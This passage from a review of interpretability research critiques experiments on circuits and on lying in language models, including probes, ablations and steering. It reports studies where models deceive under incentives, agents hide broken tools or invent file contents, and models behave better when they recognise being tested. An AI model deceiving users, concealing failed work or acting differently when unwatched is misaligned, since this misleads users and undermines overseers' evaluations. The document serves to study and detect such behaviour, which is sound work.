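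A completeness test might eliminate some of these circuits, since running a circuit by itself tests only sufficiency. But a completeness test can't show whether a neuron computes AND or OR, because both interpretations use the same circuit.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that could do the name task with every other edge set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. They also found a circuit of just three edges, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of its edges.

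They conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task that coexist in normal operation, unlike backups that respond to damage. This is doubtful because removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46.2%, about chance, although nearly all of the second circuit was still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the rest of the network stops the second circuit from working. In the latter case, the second circuit is sufficient only in the artificial setting where everything else is zero. As Chang and Bergen's test with random weights showed, a successful search is weak evidence that the model normally uses what the search finds.

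The number of circuits a search finds can therefore differ from the number of mechanisms in the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the input leads a search to circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. A search can also merge separate mechanisms into one circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers mixed two tasks that a model handled by different mechanisms, and existing methods returned a single circuit that had high faithfulness despite combining the two.

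Researchers can test every subset of a group of components if the group is small enough. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models questions that require two steps, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba, the main character of The Lion King. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied their activations from a run where the answer was the intermediate one (Simba in this example). Patching all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the correct one in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two non-overlapping subsets were each enough to change the preference.

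This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference for the right answer was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cut-off between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. Activations from unrelated questions also greatly weakened the right answer, so part of the effect is general disruption. The subsets therefore show that the model's answer can be changed in several ways, but not necessarily that several mechanisms produce "Simba".

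### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only valid one if it helps people predict and control the model. Wu and colleagues made a similar argument when they defended distributed alignment search against the charge of illusion. Méloux and colleagues also point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

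Circuits usually differ from this example, because two circuits can predict the same answers from the model but different effects of removing a part. If a model has two redundant paths, a researcher who knows only one can predict every answer of the intact model, but can't stop the behaviour by disabling that path. How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on the purpose, since knowing one sufficient path may be enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing it requires knowing all of them.

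Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their networks either, and they see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest requiring researchers either to justify causally whatever an explanation leaves out or to test the explanation against several criteria at once.

### What formal guarantees cover

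Most faithfulness scores come from a finite set of inputs, so a circuit might fail on an input that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software that proves properties of neural networks to rule this out within a chosen range. They prove two kinds of statement:

- **Input robustness:** for every input within a given distance of the chosen examples, the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's. The activations outside the circuit are fixed at a constant, such as zero.
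- **Patching robustness:** on the chosen examples, the circuit's output stays within the tolerance whichever activations replace those outside the circuit, as long as some input in a given region would produce them.

The experiments used small image-recognition networks. Of the circuits found by checking sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, were robust across the whole input region. The new method guarantees robustness for every circuit it returns, and its circuits were only slightly larger. However, it is far slower, taking about 10 minutes per circuit for handwritten digits instead of 0.3 seconds. Current verification software can't handle the largest models.

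Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit is minimal, but "minimal" has several possible meanings. Their example is a network that takes inputs p and q and combines the outputs of six components by XOR. The components output q, p, p, p XOR q, p XOR q, and 0. Equal values cancel under XOR, so the network outputs q.

The first three components form a faithful circuit, because q XOR p XOR p equals q. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of p leaves q, which is still correct. Hadad and colleagues call this three-component circuit locally minimal. Removing any group of components from a subset-minimal circuit breaks it. One copy of p and one copy of p XOR q form such a circuit. The first component alone is another, and it is also the smallest possible circuit.

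These two subset-minimal circuits have no component in common, so proving that a circuit is minimal doesn't prove that it is unique. The first component is sufficient without the two copies of p and the two copies of p XOR q, so the smallest circuit omits them. All four are still necessary in the full network, because removing any one leaves its partner with nothing to cancel it and makes the output wrong for some inputs.

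In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) give a different guarantee, which covers changes to the examples used to find a circuit. They run an existing circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. They include a component if the method selects it in nearly every run and exclude it if the method almost never does. Otherwise, they make no decision and leave the component out of the circuit. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to r examples would not change the decisions to include or exclude a component.

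In the main experiments on images, r was 1. Larger sets of examples allowed values up to 59. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary version. Both were 100% accurate.

Anani and colleagues' theorem proves that decisions about what to include in a circuit are stable under a limited number of edits to the dataset. This does not support their conclusion that the circuits provably reflect the concept and not accidents of the dataset, because if the underlying method makes the same mistake on almost every subset, the certified circuit will contain that mistake. The procedure could also discard both of two edges that do the same job. If the method selects one in half of the runs and the other in the rest, neither appears often enough to be certified.

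## Experiments on lying and deception

Researchers don't know the true mechanism of lying in any language model, so they can't check a proposed mechanism against it, as they can with compiled networks. Most experiments test whether an intervention stops a model that is already lying, and few test whether the reverse intervention makes an honest model lie. The studies also use "deception" for quite different behaviours, such as lying when instructed to and hiding a failed task from a user.

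### Removing heads from a model told to lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple factual questions, either plainly or with an instruction such as "Tell a lie." They defined two rates:

hallucination rate = 1 − P(right answer, when asked plainly)

lying rate = 1 − P(right answer, when told to lie)

The researchers kept questions with a hallucination rate below 0.1 and a lying rate above 0.9, so the model could answer correctly but reliably did not. They then searched greedily for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying most. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero lowered the lying rate to about the hallucination rate. In one example, the intact model described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads set to zero it described him as the founder of Amazon.

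Under this definition gibberish counts as lying, so the lying rate falls only if the model gives the right answer. General damage to the model can't easily explain the drop, because a broken model will almost never name the capital of Australia by accident.

The result doesn't show whether the heads produce the lie or only carry the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues' other experiments make the second possibility plausible. Chat models insert a few fixed tokens between the user's question and the answer, and the middle layers at these positions already favoured wrong answers such as "Sydney". These positions read the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the word "lie" at around layers 11 and 12. The last position then read the result at around layer 13. Blocking any of these steps disrupted the lying. But a model that can't read the word "lie" will simply answer the question,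 so a head can be necessary for the lie even if it only carries the instruction.

Researchers could distinguish the two roles by checking whether the same heads matter for unrelated instructions, such as answering in French, or by removing the heads when the model lies without being told to. Huan and colleagues report that the ablation also reduces deception in longer conversations, but their example still contains an explicit instruction to lie.

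The ablation also doesn't test whether the 12 heads are sufficient for lying. To test that, an experimenter would copy the heads' activations from lying runs into runs where the model answers plainly. Huan and colleagues built steering directions for lying, but these act on the whole residual stream in layers 10 to 15, so even successful steering wouldn't show that the 12 heads can produce a lie.

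### Removing features that a truth probe reads

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that a truth probe relies on are the ones that determine the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and gave it statements to judge true or false. At layer 20, they ranked 16,384 SAE features in two ways:

alignment with the probe = |w·d|

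sensitivity of the answer = average size of the change in (logit of "True" − logit of "False") per unit change in the feature

Here w is the probe's weights and d is the feature's direction. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though that is about 20 times as many as chance would give.

They then removed three sets of features: those near the top of both rankings ("shared"), those near the top of the probe's ranking only, and random ones. The first column of results comes from the main experiment. For the second column, they ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half.

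| Features removed | Answers that changed | Answers that changed, held-out half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| shared | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) | 12.2% |
| probe-only | 6% | 8.5% |
| random | 1% | 1.0% |

The model always gave a valid answer, so the changes don't come from broken output. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features did, but it changed fewer answers. A feature can therefore strongly influence a probe's reading while only weakly influencing the model's behavior.

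The contrast between the two sets is less impressive than it looks in the main figures. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because altering them slightly shifts the answer, so removing them was likely to have a larger effect. The difference between shared and probe-only features also shrinks to less than four percentage points on the held-out half.

On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Changing an answer to "False" corrects a lie if the statement is false, but turns an honest answer into a lie if the statement is true. When told to deceive, the model was right on 40% of statements, and removing the features did not raise this figure. The experiment is evidence that the shared features are necessary for some "True" answers, honest or not, but it does not show that they are necessary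 for lying.

### Removing the direction of a false word

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied how Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, responds to falsehoods from the user. When a question took a falsehood for granted, as in "Which museums should I visit in Florence, the capital of Italy?", the model accepted it for 18 of 25 facts. When the prompt instead stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for only one to four facts, depending on the wording.

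Davide and Collovà read the intermediate layers with a lens, a method that estimates which words an activation will lead the model to output and gives a direction for each word. They looked for cases where the model repeated the falsehood although the lens ranked the right word highly. In 25 such cases, they projected out the direction of the false word ("Florence" in the example above) at a band of layers between 19 and 29. The model then gave the right answer in 11 of them. Projecting out a random direction, the direction of an unrelated word or the direction of the right word never restored the right answer.

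They also trained a probe to detect truth from the model's activations. The probe was right 77% of the time on new prompts, but projecting out its direction restored none of the 25 answers either. Davide and Collovà conclude that being able to read a property from a model's activations does not imply control over what the model generates.

That conclusion is sound in general, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Removing the direction of a false word makes that word harder to output, so the model can output the true answer instead. Removing a direction that separates truth from falsehood does not favor the true answer, so zero recoveries would be unsurprising even if the model relied on that direction. The same goes for removing the direction of the right word. To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, an experimenter could push activations toward the truthful side, or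 project the direction out when the model is answering correctly and see whether it starts to fail.

In the 11 recoveries, the model gave the right answer once the false word was removed, although it could have given another wrong one. This shows that the right answer was often the model's next choice. In the other 14 cases, removing the false word was not enough to recover the right answer. A model can behave this way without intending to mislead, since one that goes along with a mistaken question may just be answering what the user asked.

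### Replacing a deceptive sentence's activations

*The Point of No Return* studies lies that models tell without being asked to. Merrill and Srivastava put four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act, into situations that reward deception. The model plays a bluffing card game, sells a used car with hidden defects, recommends investments on commission, negotiates a job offer, or guides someone through a maze for a fee per instruction. The rules of each situation determine whether an action counts as deceptive, so no judge is needed.

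To find where a model commits to deceiving, researchers cut off its reasoning at different points, sampled 50 continuations from each point and counted how many ended in deception. They recorded a commitment wherever adding one sentence raised the deception rate by more than 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of deceptive reasoning traces contained a commitment, typically a little past halfway through.

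The patching experiment compares two sentences that could follow the same opening, one that commits the model to deception and one from an honest continuation. Merrill and Srivastava copied the activations of selected heads from the honest sentence into the run on the deceptive one. They measured how much this lowered the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the deceptive sentence.

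The number of heads ranged from 8 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (0.8% of its heads) to 128 in GPT-OSS-20B (8.3%). Patching them lowered the average token probability by 45.5% to 75.4% in new examples of the card game. The researchers had picked the smallest set that achieved at least 50% on other examples of the same game, so a large effect there partly results from the selection. The other four situations are a better test, and in those the same heads lowered the probability by 30.7% to 77.3%. Patching random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B.

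These percentages measure the probability of one particular wording. If the average token probability halves, a ten-token sentence becomes about a thousand times less likely, but the model could still tell the same lie in other words. Patching in activations from any different sentence might also make the original wording less likely. As a control, Merrill and Srivastava used activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces. In every model, these suppressed the original sentence less than activations from honest sentences did. But the honest sentences continued the same opening as the original sentence and the control sentences did not, so the two patches differ in context as well as in honesty. Another deceptive sentence sampled from the same opening would be a closer control.

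They also tested behaviour directly in one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They averaged the difference between honest and deceptive activations in the selected heads and added it while the model wrote the next 50 tokens. The rate of deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. This confirms that the heads affect more than the probability of a fixed sentence, but the effect is much smaller than one might expect from the patching figures. The labels add some uncertainty too, because any move off the shortest path in the maze counts as deceptive, even if the guide is only confused.

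All the patches copy activations from the run on the honest sentence into the run on the deceptive one, so they test only whether the heads' deceptive activations are necessary for the deceptive sentence. The reverse patch would need no new data, because the comparison already includes both sentences. The experimenter would copy the deceptive activations into the run on the honest sentence and check whether that sentence becomes less probable. A stronger test would let the model continue freely from the patched state and count how often it deceives.

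### A direction that detects lies but doesn't produce them

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested whether adding a supposed deception direction to honest runs would make Qwen2.5-1.5B lie. The model answered factual questions either plainly or under a role-playing instruction that led it to give wrong answers. Nyoma took the mean difference between the activations in the two conditions and added it to the model's activations while it answered eight questions it normally got right.

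After the intervention, none of the eight answers contained the right word, but they were not lies in any useful sense. The model replaced "Mercury" with "Harmony" and "Everest" with "Snowfall", and at moderate strengths it tended to express uncertainty. Nyoma therefore required the answer to contain a specific, plausible falsehood, and the success rate fell to zero out of eight at every layer and strength. Subtracting the direction from lying runs did not restore the truth in any of eight cases.

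Nyoma concludes that deception in these models is readable but not writable, contrasting the failure to steer with a detector that ranked lies above honest answers with an average AUROC of 0.933. However, the detector doesn't use the steering direction. To make the detector work across model families, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations on 48 neutral prompts, trained a classifier on these similarities in one family, and tested it in another. The steering direction was a difference of raw activations within a single model. Failing to steer with that direction doesn't show that what the detector picks up has no causal role.

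The detector may also respond partly to the form of the prompt, since the instructions to lie were longer than the plain questions. When Nyoma padded the plain questions to the same length, the detector still transferred between the Qwen and SmolLM2 models, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0. Nyoma could not tell whether this drop reflected a flaw in the detector or Phi-3's unusual sensitivity to the padding.

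Eight questions are also too few to rule out a modest effect, since a method that worked on 30% of questions would still fail on all eight about 6% of the time. Steering did help in a separate experiment, in which Nyoma fine-tuned GPT-2 small to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase. Steering that model toward honesty raised the average number of right answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20. The negative result therefore applies only to instructed lies in one small model.

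*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compares two versions of each of five models, one fine-tuned on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A probe found a direction that separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly. But steering along that direction measurably changed the models' answers only at strengths that also disrupted their fluency, so the experiment gave no reliable evidence that the direction has a causal role.

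The probe may not have been detecting dishonesty. Zolfaghari found that this kind of fine-tuning leaves a trace that a probe can detect almost perfectly, whatever the training data contain. This trace was largely, but not entirely, separate from the one that distinguished right from wrong answers. Detection using the direction also fell to about chance on paraphrases of the same questions. A direction tied to the wording of particular questions would be a poor candidate for a general control over lying.

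### Steering that does make a model lie

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got the opposite result with a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt described a situation and stated a fact, and a user then asked about that fact. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest or to deceive. Others contained no such instruction but gave the model an incentive to deceive. Luikham distinguished fabrication, where the model asserts something false, from omission, where it leaves out the relevant fact.

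Luikham took the mean difference in activations between deceptive and honest runs at the last token of the prompt and added or subtracted it at layers 19 to 32 while the model wrote its answer. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for deception. The table shows the average scores for a direction taken from the instructed lies.

| Prompt | Type of deception | No steering | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
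| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| incentive to deceive | fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 |
| incentive to deceive | omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 |
| instruction to deceive | fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | – |
| instruction to be honest | fabrication | 0.0 | – | 78.3 |
| instruction to deceive | omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | – |
| instruction to be honest | omission | 1.1 | – | 82.1 |

Adding the fabrication direction made the model assert falsehoods even when it was prompted to be honest, and subtracting it nearly eliminated fabrication when the model was prompted to deceive. At the fixed strength used, the first result is evidence that the direction is sufficient for fabrication, and the second is evidence that it is necessary. Higher strengths made the model's text less coherent, so Luikham based the main results on a strength that avoided this.

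The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so its average score was already low and fell only from 6.2 to 1.3. Luikham therefore took only the scenarios where the model had fabricated and counted how many became honest. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of them honest, compared with 86% for a direction derived from unprompted lies and 35% for random directions. The last figure is high for a random direction, and part of it may have nothing to do with steering. If the model's answers vary, some scenarios chosen because the model fabricated will produce honest answers on a second attempt anyway. The difference from the random directions is still large, although the number of scenarios was small.

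Luikham's results also reverse the usual mismatch between reading and steering. Directions from the last token of the prompt steered better than directions from the answer, even though probes detected deception much better on the answer. On prompts with an incentive but no instruction to deceive, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the answer would be deceptive with 53% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A probe on the answer itself was 93% accurate.

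The directions from instructed and unprompted lies were also almost perpendicular at the last token of the prompt, with a cosine similarity of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Luikham measured these at layer 35, just after the steered layers. Both directions changed the scores for both kinds of prompt, although the unprompted direction was much weaker at inducing fabrication. If steering along either of two nearly perpendicular directions can produce deceptive answers, neither direction is likely to be necessary for them, and a model could lie while activity along either one stays low.

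### Steering agents away from false reports

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied deception by agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks it couldn't complete because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could report the problem or hide it, for example by making up the file's contents. A detector that used only activations from before the agent revealed its choice predicted that choice with an AUROC of about 0.9.

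For runs that the detector flagged, Li and colleagues added the mean difference between honest and deceptive runs at every layer. The test set contained 250 runs of each kind, and steering lowered the share of deceptive runs from 50% to 27%. The detector had flagged 264 runs, and the results for these are more revealing than the overall rate:

| Flagged runs | Became or stayed honest | Became or stayed deceptive | Invalid |
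| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 216 originally deceptive | 121 (56%) | 88 (41%) | 7 (3%) |
| 48 originally honest | 35 (73%) | 13 (27%) | 0 |

Steering toward honesty turned 13 honest runs deceptive. A direction that only added honesty shouldn't do this, so part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model, perhaps mostly in runs where the agent could easily have been either honest or deceptive. Steering still favoured honesty, changing 56% of deceptive runs but only 27% of honest ones. Steering with random directions of the same strength would show how much of the 56% comes from disturbance, but Li and colleagues compare the results only with unsteered runs. They also don't steer honest agents in the opposite direction to see whether the agents begin to hide failures.

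### Removing a model's awareness of being tested

Developers of the most capable models face the problem that a model may behave honestly in a test because it recognises the test, and then deceive people in ordinary use. If so, the model's representation of being tested is necessary for its honesty in the test, and removing that representation should make it deceive there too.

Anthropic ran this experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and published the results in the model's system card in February 2026. Its researchers built four directions from pairs of prompts. One pair described the assistant as either being tested in a simulated conversation or talking with a user. The researchers subtracted each direction throughout the model, at about the greatest strength that did not produce strange output. For comparison, they also subtracted directions built from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train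 arriving at a station or leaving it.

The direction from the testing prompts had the clearest effect. Subtracting it in long conversations that another model conducted to look for misconduct made Claude less likely to mention being tested and moderately more likely to misbehave. Cooperation with users who wanted to cause harm and with harmful operator instructions increased most, while unprompted deception of users increased less. The other directions and the random ones had smaller effects.

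Anthropic also tested for particular behaviours. In one test, Claude was instructed to mislead a user subtly, and its deception score stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers subtracted. Rates of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime also stayed near zero.

These results support the claim that the direction from the testing prompts contributes to Claude's refusal of harmful requests. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Claude may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test, or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, even in ordinary use. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them, because removing the direction would increase cooperation in both cases.

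The results give no evidence that Claude's honesty in the dedicated deception test depends on these directions. But they don't show that Claude would stay honest if it were unaware of being tested, because that awareness did not disappear. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Subtracting the testing direction nearly eliminated Claude's mentions of the test, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly large share of transcripts. A necessity test can easily miss a real dependence when the removal is incomplete, just as an ablation can when backup components remain.

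An increase in deception would have shown that awareness of testing holds deception back, but it wouldn't have identified the part of the network that produces deception either. Similarly, removing a sprinkler can let a fire spread without revealing what started it.

The same kind of experiment had a larger effect on an earlier model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests of this type, and *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that subtracting the awareness direction raised that model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. Awareness was apparently necessary for the perfect score, but the model still behaved well in 92% of cases without the direction. The 8% figure covers misalignment in general, not deception specifically. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, a summary titled *Evaluation Awareness* describes a pattern similar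 to that of Opus 4.6, in which the model cooperated more with misuse and the effects on deception were limited.

### Where the results conflict

Only two of the experiments on lying tested both whether a direction could stop lies and whether it could start them, and they disagree:

| Study | Effect on existing lies | Effect on honest runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huan and colleagues, 12 heads | lying falls to the hallucination rate | not tested |
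| Tiwari and colleagues | answers shift to "False", no gain in honesty | not tested |
| Davide and Collovà | truth restored in 11 of 25 cases | not tested |
| *The Point of No Return* | deceptive sentence less likely; deception falls from 63.0% to 51.9% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | deceptive runs fall from 50% to 27% | not tested in reverse |
| Nyoma, Qwen2.5-1.5B | truth restored in 0 of 8 cases | 0 of 8 coherent lies |
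| Luikham | fabrication score falls from 92.8 to 6.9 | fabrication score rises from 0.0 to 78.3 |

The successful removals may involve different mechanisms. To lie on request, a model has to read the request, identify the truth, choose something else and put it into words, and an intervention at any of these steps can prevent the lie. Huan and colleagues' heads may act at the first step. The false-word directions in Minerva-7B act near the last step, when the model is about to name the wrong answer. Both can be necessary for a lie even if neither is specific to deception. Researchers who run removal experiments at different steps are therefore likely to keep finding new "deception" components.

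The conflict between Nyoma and Luikham is harder to explain, since both added a mean difference between deceptive and honest runs. One model is nearly 50 times larger than the other, and the smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, may not be able to turn a general push toward deception into a plausible falsehood. The prompts also differ, since Luikham's stated the relevant fact and so gave the model a specific claim to contradict. Nyoma's main direction came from role-play, and adding it produced what looked like fiction, so the direction may have represented the genre more than the deception. However, Nyoma also tried a direction from a bluffing game, and it did no better.

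The scoring may account for some of the difference. Nyoma required a particular kind of wrong answer, while Luikham's judge scored fabrication and coherence separately. "Harmony" in place of "Mercury" would fail Nyoma's criterion but might score well as a fabrication. Luikham compared the judge with a human on 120 answers, and they agreed 85% of the time on whether an answer was a fabrication, but this doesn't show whether the steered answers were believable lies. Applying Nyoma's criterion to the steered answers of the 70-billion-parameter model would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring. Running Luikham's prompts on the smaller model would then help to separate the effect of the prompts from that of model size.

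## What a claim about a deception mechanism has to state

Someone who reports finding "the deception circuit" in a model may be making any of five claims: a signal is present when the model deceives, removing a part stops the deception, activating the part causes deception, the part is the mechanism, or disabling it makes the model safe. These claims need different evidence, and most experiments on lying support only one or two.

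The wording of papers often hides the difference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* used a language model to compare 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. The wording of 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method could support. A typical example is calling a patching result "the circuit", which implies that no other circuit exists. The percentage is rough, because it ranged from 34% to 66% when eight models repeated the classification with a fixed prompt. The paper also notes that loose wording doesn't make the findings wrong.

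### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Most important control | Result that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The signal is present when the model deceives | Train a probe, then try it on new lies and new honest answers | Cases where lying no longer coincides with something else, such as disobeying an instruction | The probe falls to chance or follows the other property |
| Removing it stops the deception | Remove the part in runs where the model lies, and count honest answers | An equally large removal that carries no information about lying | The lies continue, or the control stops just as many |
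| Inducing it produces deception | Supply the part's lying activity in honest runs, and count coherent lies | An equally large push that carries no information about lying | The model only makes errors, or the control produces just as many lies |
| It is the mechanism | Show that ordinary lies use the part, and trace what it reads and what it changes | A search for other routes, and tests on unrelated tasks | Ordinary lies occur without it, or it only passes on instructions of any kind |
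| Disabling it makes the model safe | Disable the part, then try hard to make the model deceive | Situations and kinds of deception that played no role in finding the part | The model still deceives in any realistic situation |

A refutation applies only to the part, layer, strength and prompts that the researchers tested.

### What a probe detects

A probe that detects lies may be responding to something that merely accompanies them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either one. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the true bit must have an AUROC of 0.9 for the answer the model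 should give.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had more training data, which may account for part of the improvement, but its score still shows that the activations contained the true bit. Although the second probe decoded the true bit perfectly, steering the model along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

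von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built test sets that separate truth from three properties that often accompany it. In one set, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The choices are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. The other sets separate truth from how probable an answer is and from what the character played by the model believes. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after training on examples that included conflicts between truth and instructions, so the failures probably come from the training data and not from probing itself.

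### A stricter control than a random direction

Random directions are the usual control for removal and induction, but they can be too weak. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. The cause was a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that identified the option and intervened on it while the model explained its answer.

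In the strongest case, the effect was reliably larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then shuffled the labels, so that they no longer matched the options the expert had named, and fitted another direction in the same way. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so only the remaining 24% to 39% could depend on which option the expert had named.

Researchers can apply the same control to lying by shuffling the labels "lie" and "honest" among their runs, recalculating the direction, and adding or removing it. They should also measure how far each intervention moves the activations, because projecting out one direction can remove much more than projecting out another. If the real direction does no better than the shuffled one, Eftekharizadeh's rule is to call its role "not established", since the model may use the information in a way the experiment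 missed.

### Why induced lies may differ from ordinary ones

Suppose that part A of a model produces its ordinary lies, and part B helps it write false statements for fictional characters. Both send their output to the same later layers. Artificially activating B could make the model lie to a user, even though B is inactive whenever the model lies to users on its own. This result would show that the later layers can turn B's signal into a lie, but not that they normally receive that signal when the model lies.

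To connect induced lies to ordinary ones, researchers have to show that the same part of the model is active to a similar degree in ordinary lies and that removing it prevents those lies. They can strengthen the case by inducing lies with activations copied at their original strength from a run in which the model lied without intervention, because the model reaches those values by itself.

A part that passes all these tests may still only carry the instruction to lie. To call it the mechanism, researchers also need to know what information the part uses and what it does with that information. *Causality is Key* makes a similar distinction about refusals of harmful requests. A successful intervention on a part supports the claim that changing the part changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the part is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks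 (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

### Why the safety claim is the strongest

Disabling one part of a model prevents all deception only if every route to deception that the model might take in deployment passes through that part. A removal experiment can test only the routes that its prompts activate. If every prompt tells the model to lie, the experiment doesn't test whether disabling the part would stop the model from hiding a failed task to avoid criticism.

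Running the same prompts more often only improves the estimate for prompts of that kind. If the model deceives in none of 300 independent runs after the mechanism is removed, the true rate of deception on such prompts is probably below 1%, since the usual 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs. These runs don't put any limit on the rate for other kinds of prompts.

Some evidence suggests that different kinds of deception look different inside a model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. The best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is inflated because the probes were chosen after their results were known, and one mechanism could still produce different signals. Even so, the result is a reason to expect several mechanisms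 of deception.

Testing in new situations, as *The Point of No Return* did with its selected heads, makes a broader claim more plausible. To support a claim of safety, testers should also try to defeat the intervention, and repeat the tests after any further training, because that training could create new routes to deception. Showing that a model is honest would still not show that it is safe, since a model that never deceived anyone could cause harm openly.

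### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers remove a part of a model in 100 runs where the model lies. Then, in 100 runs where the model is honest, they induce the activity the part has when the model lies.

| Experiment | Coherent lies | Honest answers | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| part removed in 100 lying runs | 30 | 60 | 10 incoherent answers |
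| part induced in 100 honest runs | 15 | 60 | 25 plain errors |

The researchers could report that removal stopped 70% of the lies and that induction made 40% of the answers false. Both figures are correct, but they overstate the part's importance, because ten of the 70 stopped lies became incoherent answers and 25 of the 40 false answers were mistakes rather than lies. Not counting those cases as successes gives the more informative figures of 60% for removal and 15% for induction, with 95% confidence intervals of about 50–69% and 9–23%.

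| Sentence | Do the numbers support it? |
| --- | --- |
| "The part is more active when the model lies." | No, because nobody compared its activity in lies and honest answers. |
| "After we removed the part, the model answered honestly in 60 of 100 runs where it had lied." | Yes. |
| "The model can't lie on these prompts without the part." | No, because 30 lies remained. |
| "After we induced the part's activity, the model lied in 15 of 100 honest runs." | Yes. |
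| "The part is usually enough to make the model lie." | No, because 85 runs produced no coherent lie. |
| "The part is the deception mechanism." | No. |
| "Disabling the part makes the model safe." | No, and the 30 remaining lies refute it. |

The two supported sentences describe what happened after the interventions. To show that the interventions caused it, the researchers need controls. Suppose they rerun the 100 lying prompts without removing anything, and the model answers honestly 20 times. Removal then accounts for about 40 of the 60 honest answers. If a direction computed from shuffled labels induces 12 lies in the honest runs, the 15 lies induced by the real direction are weak evidence that its effect is specific.

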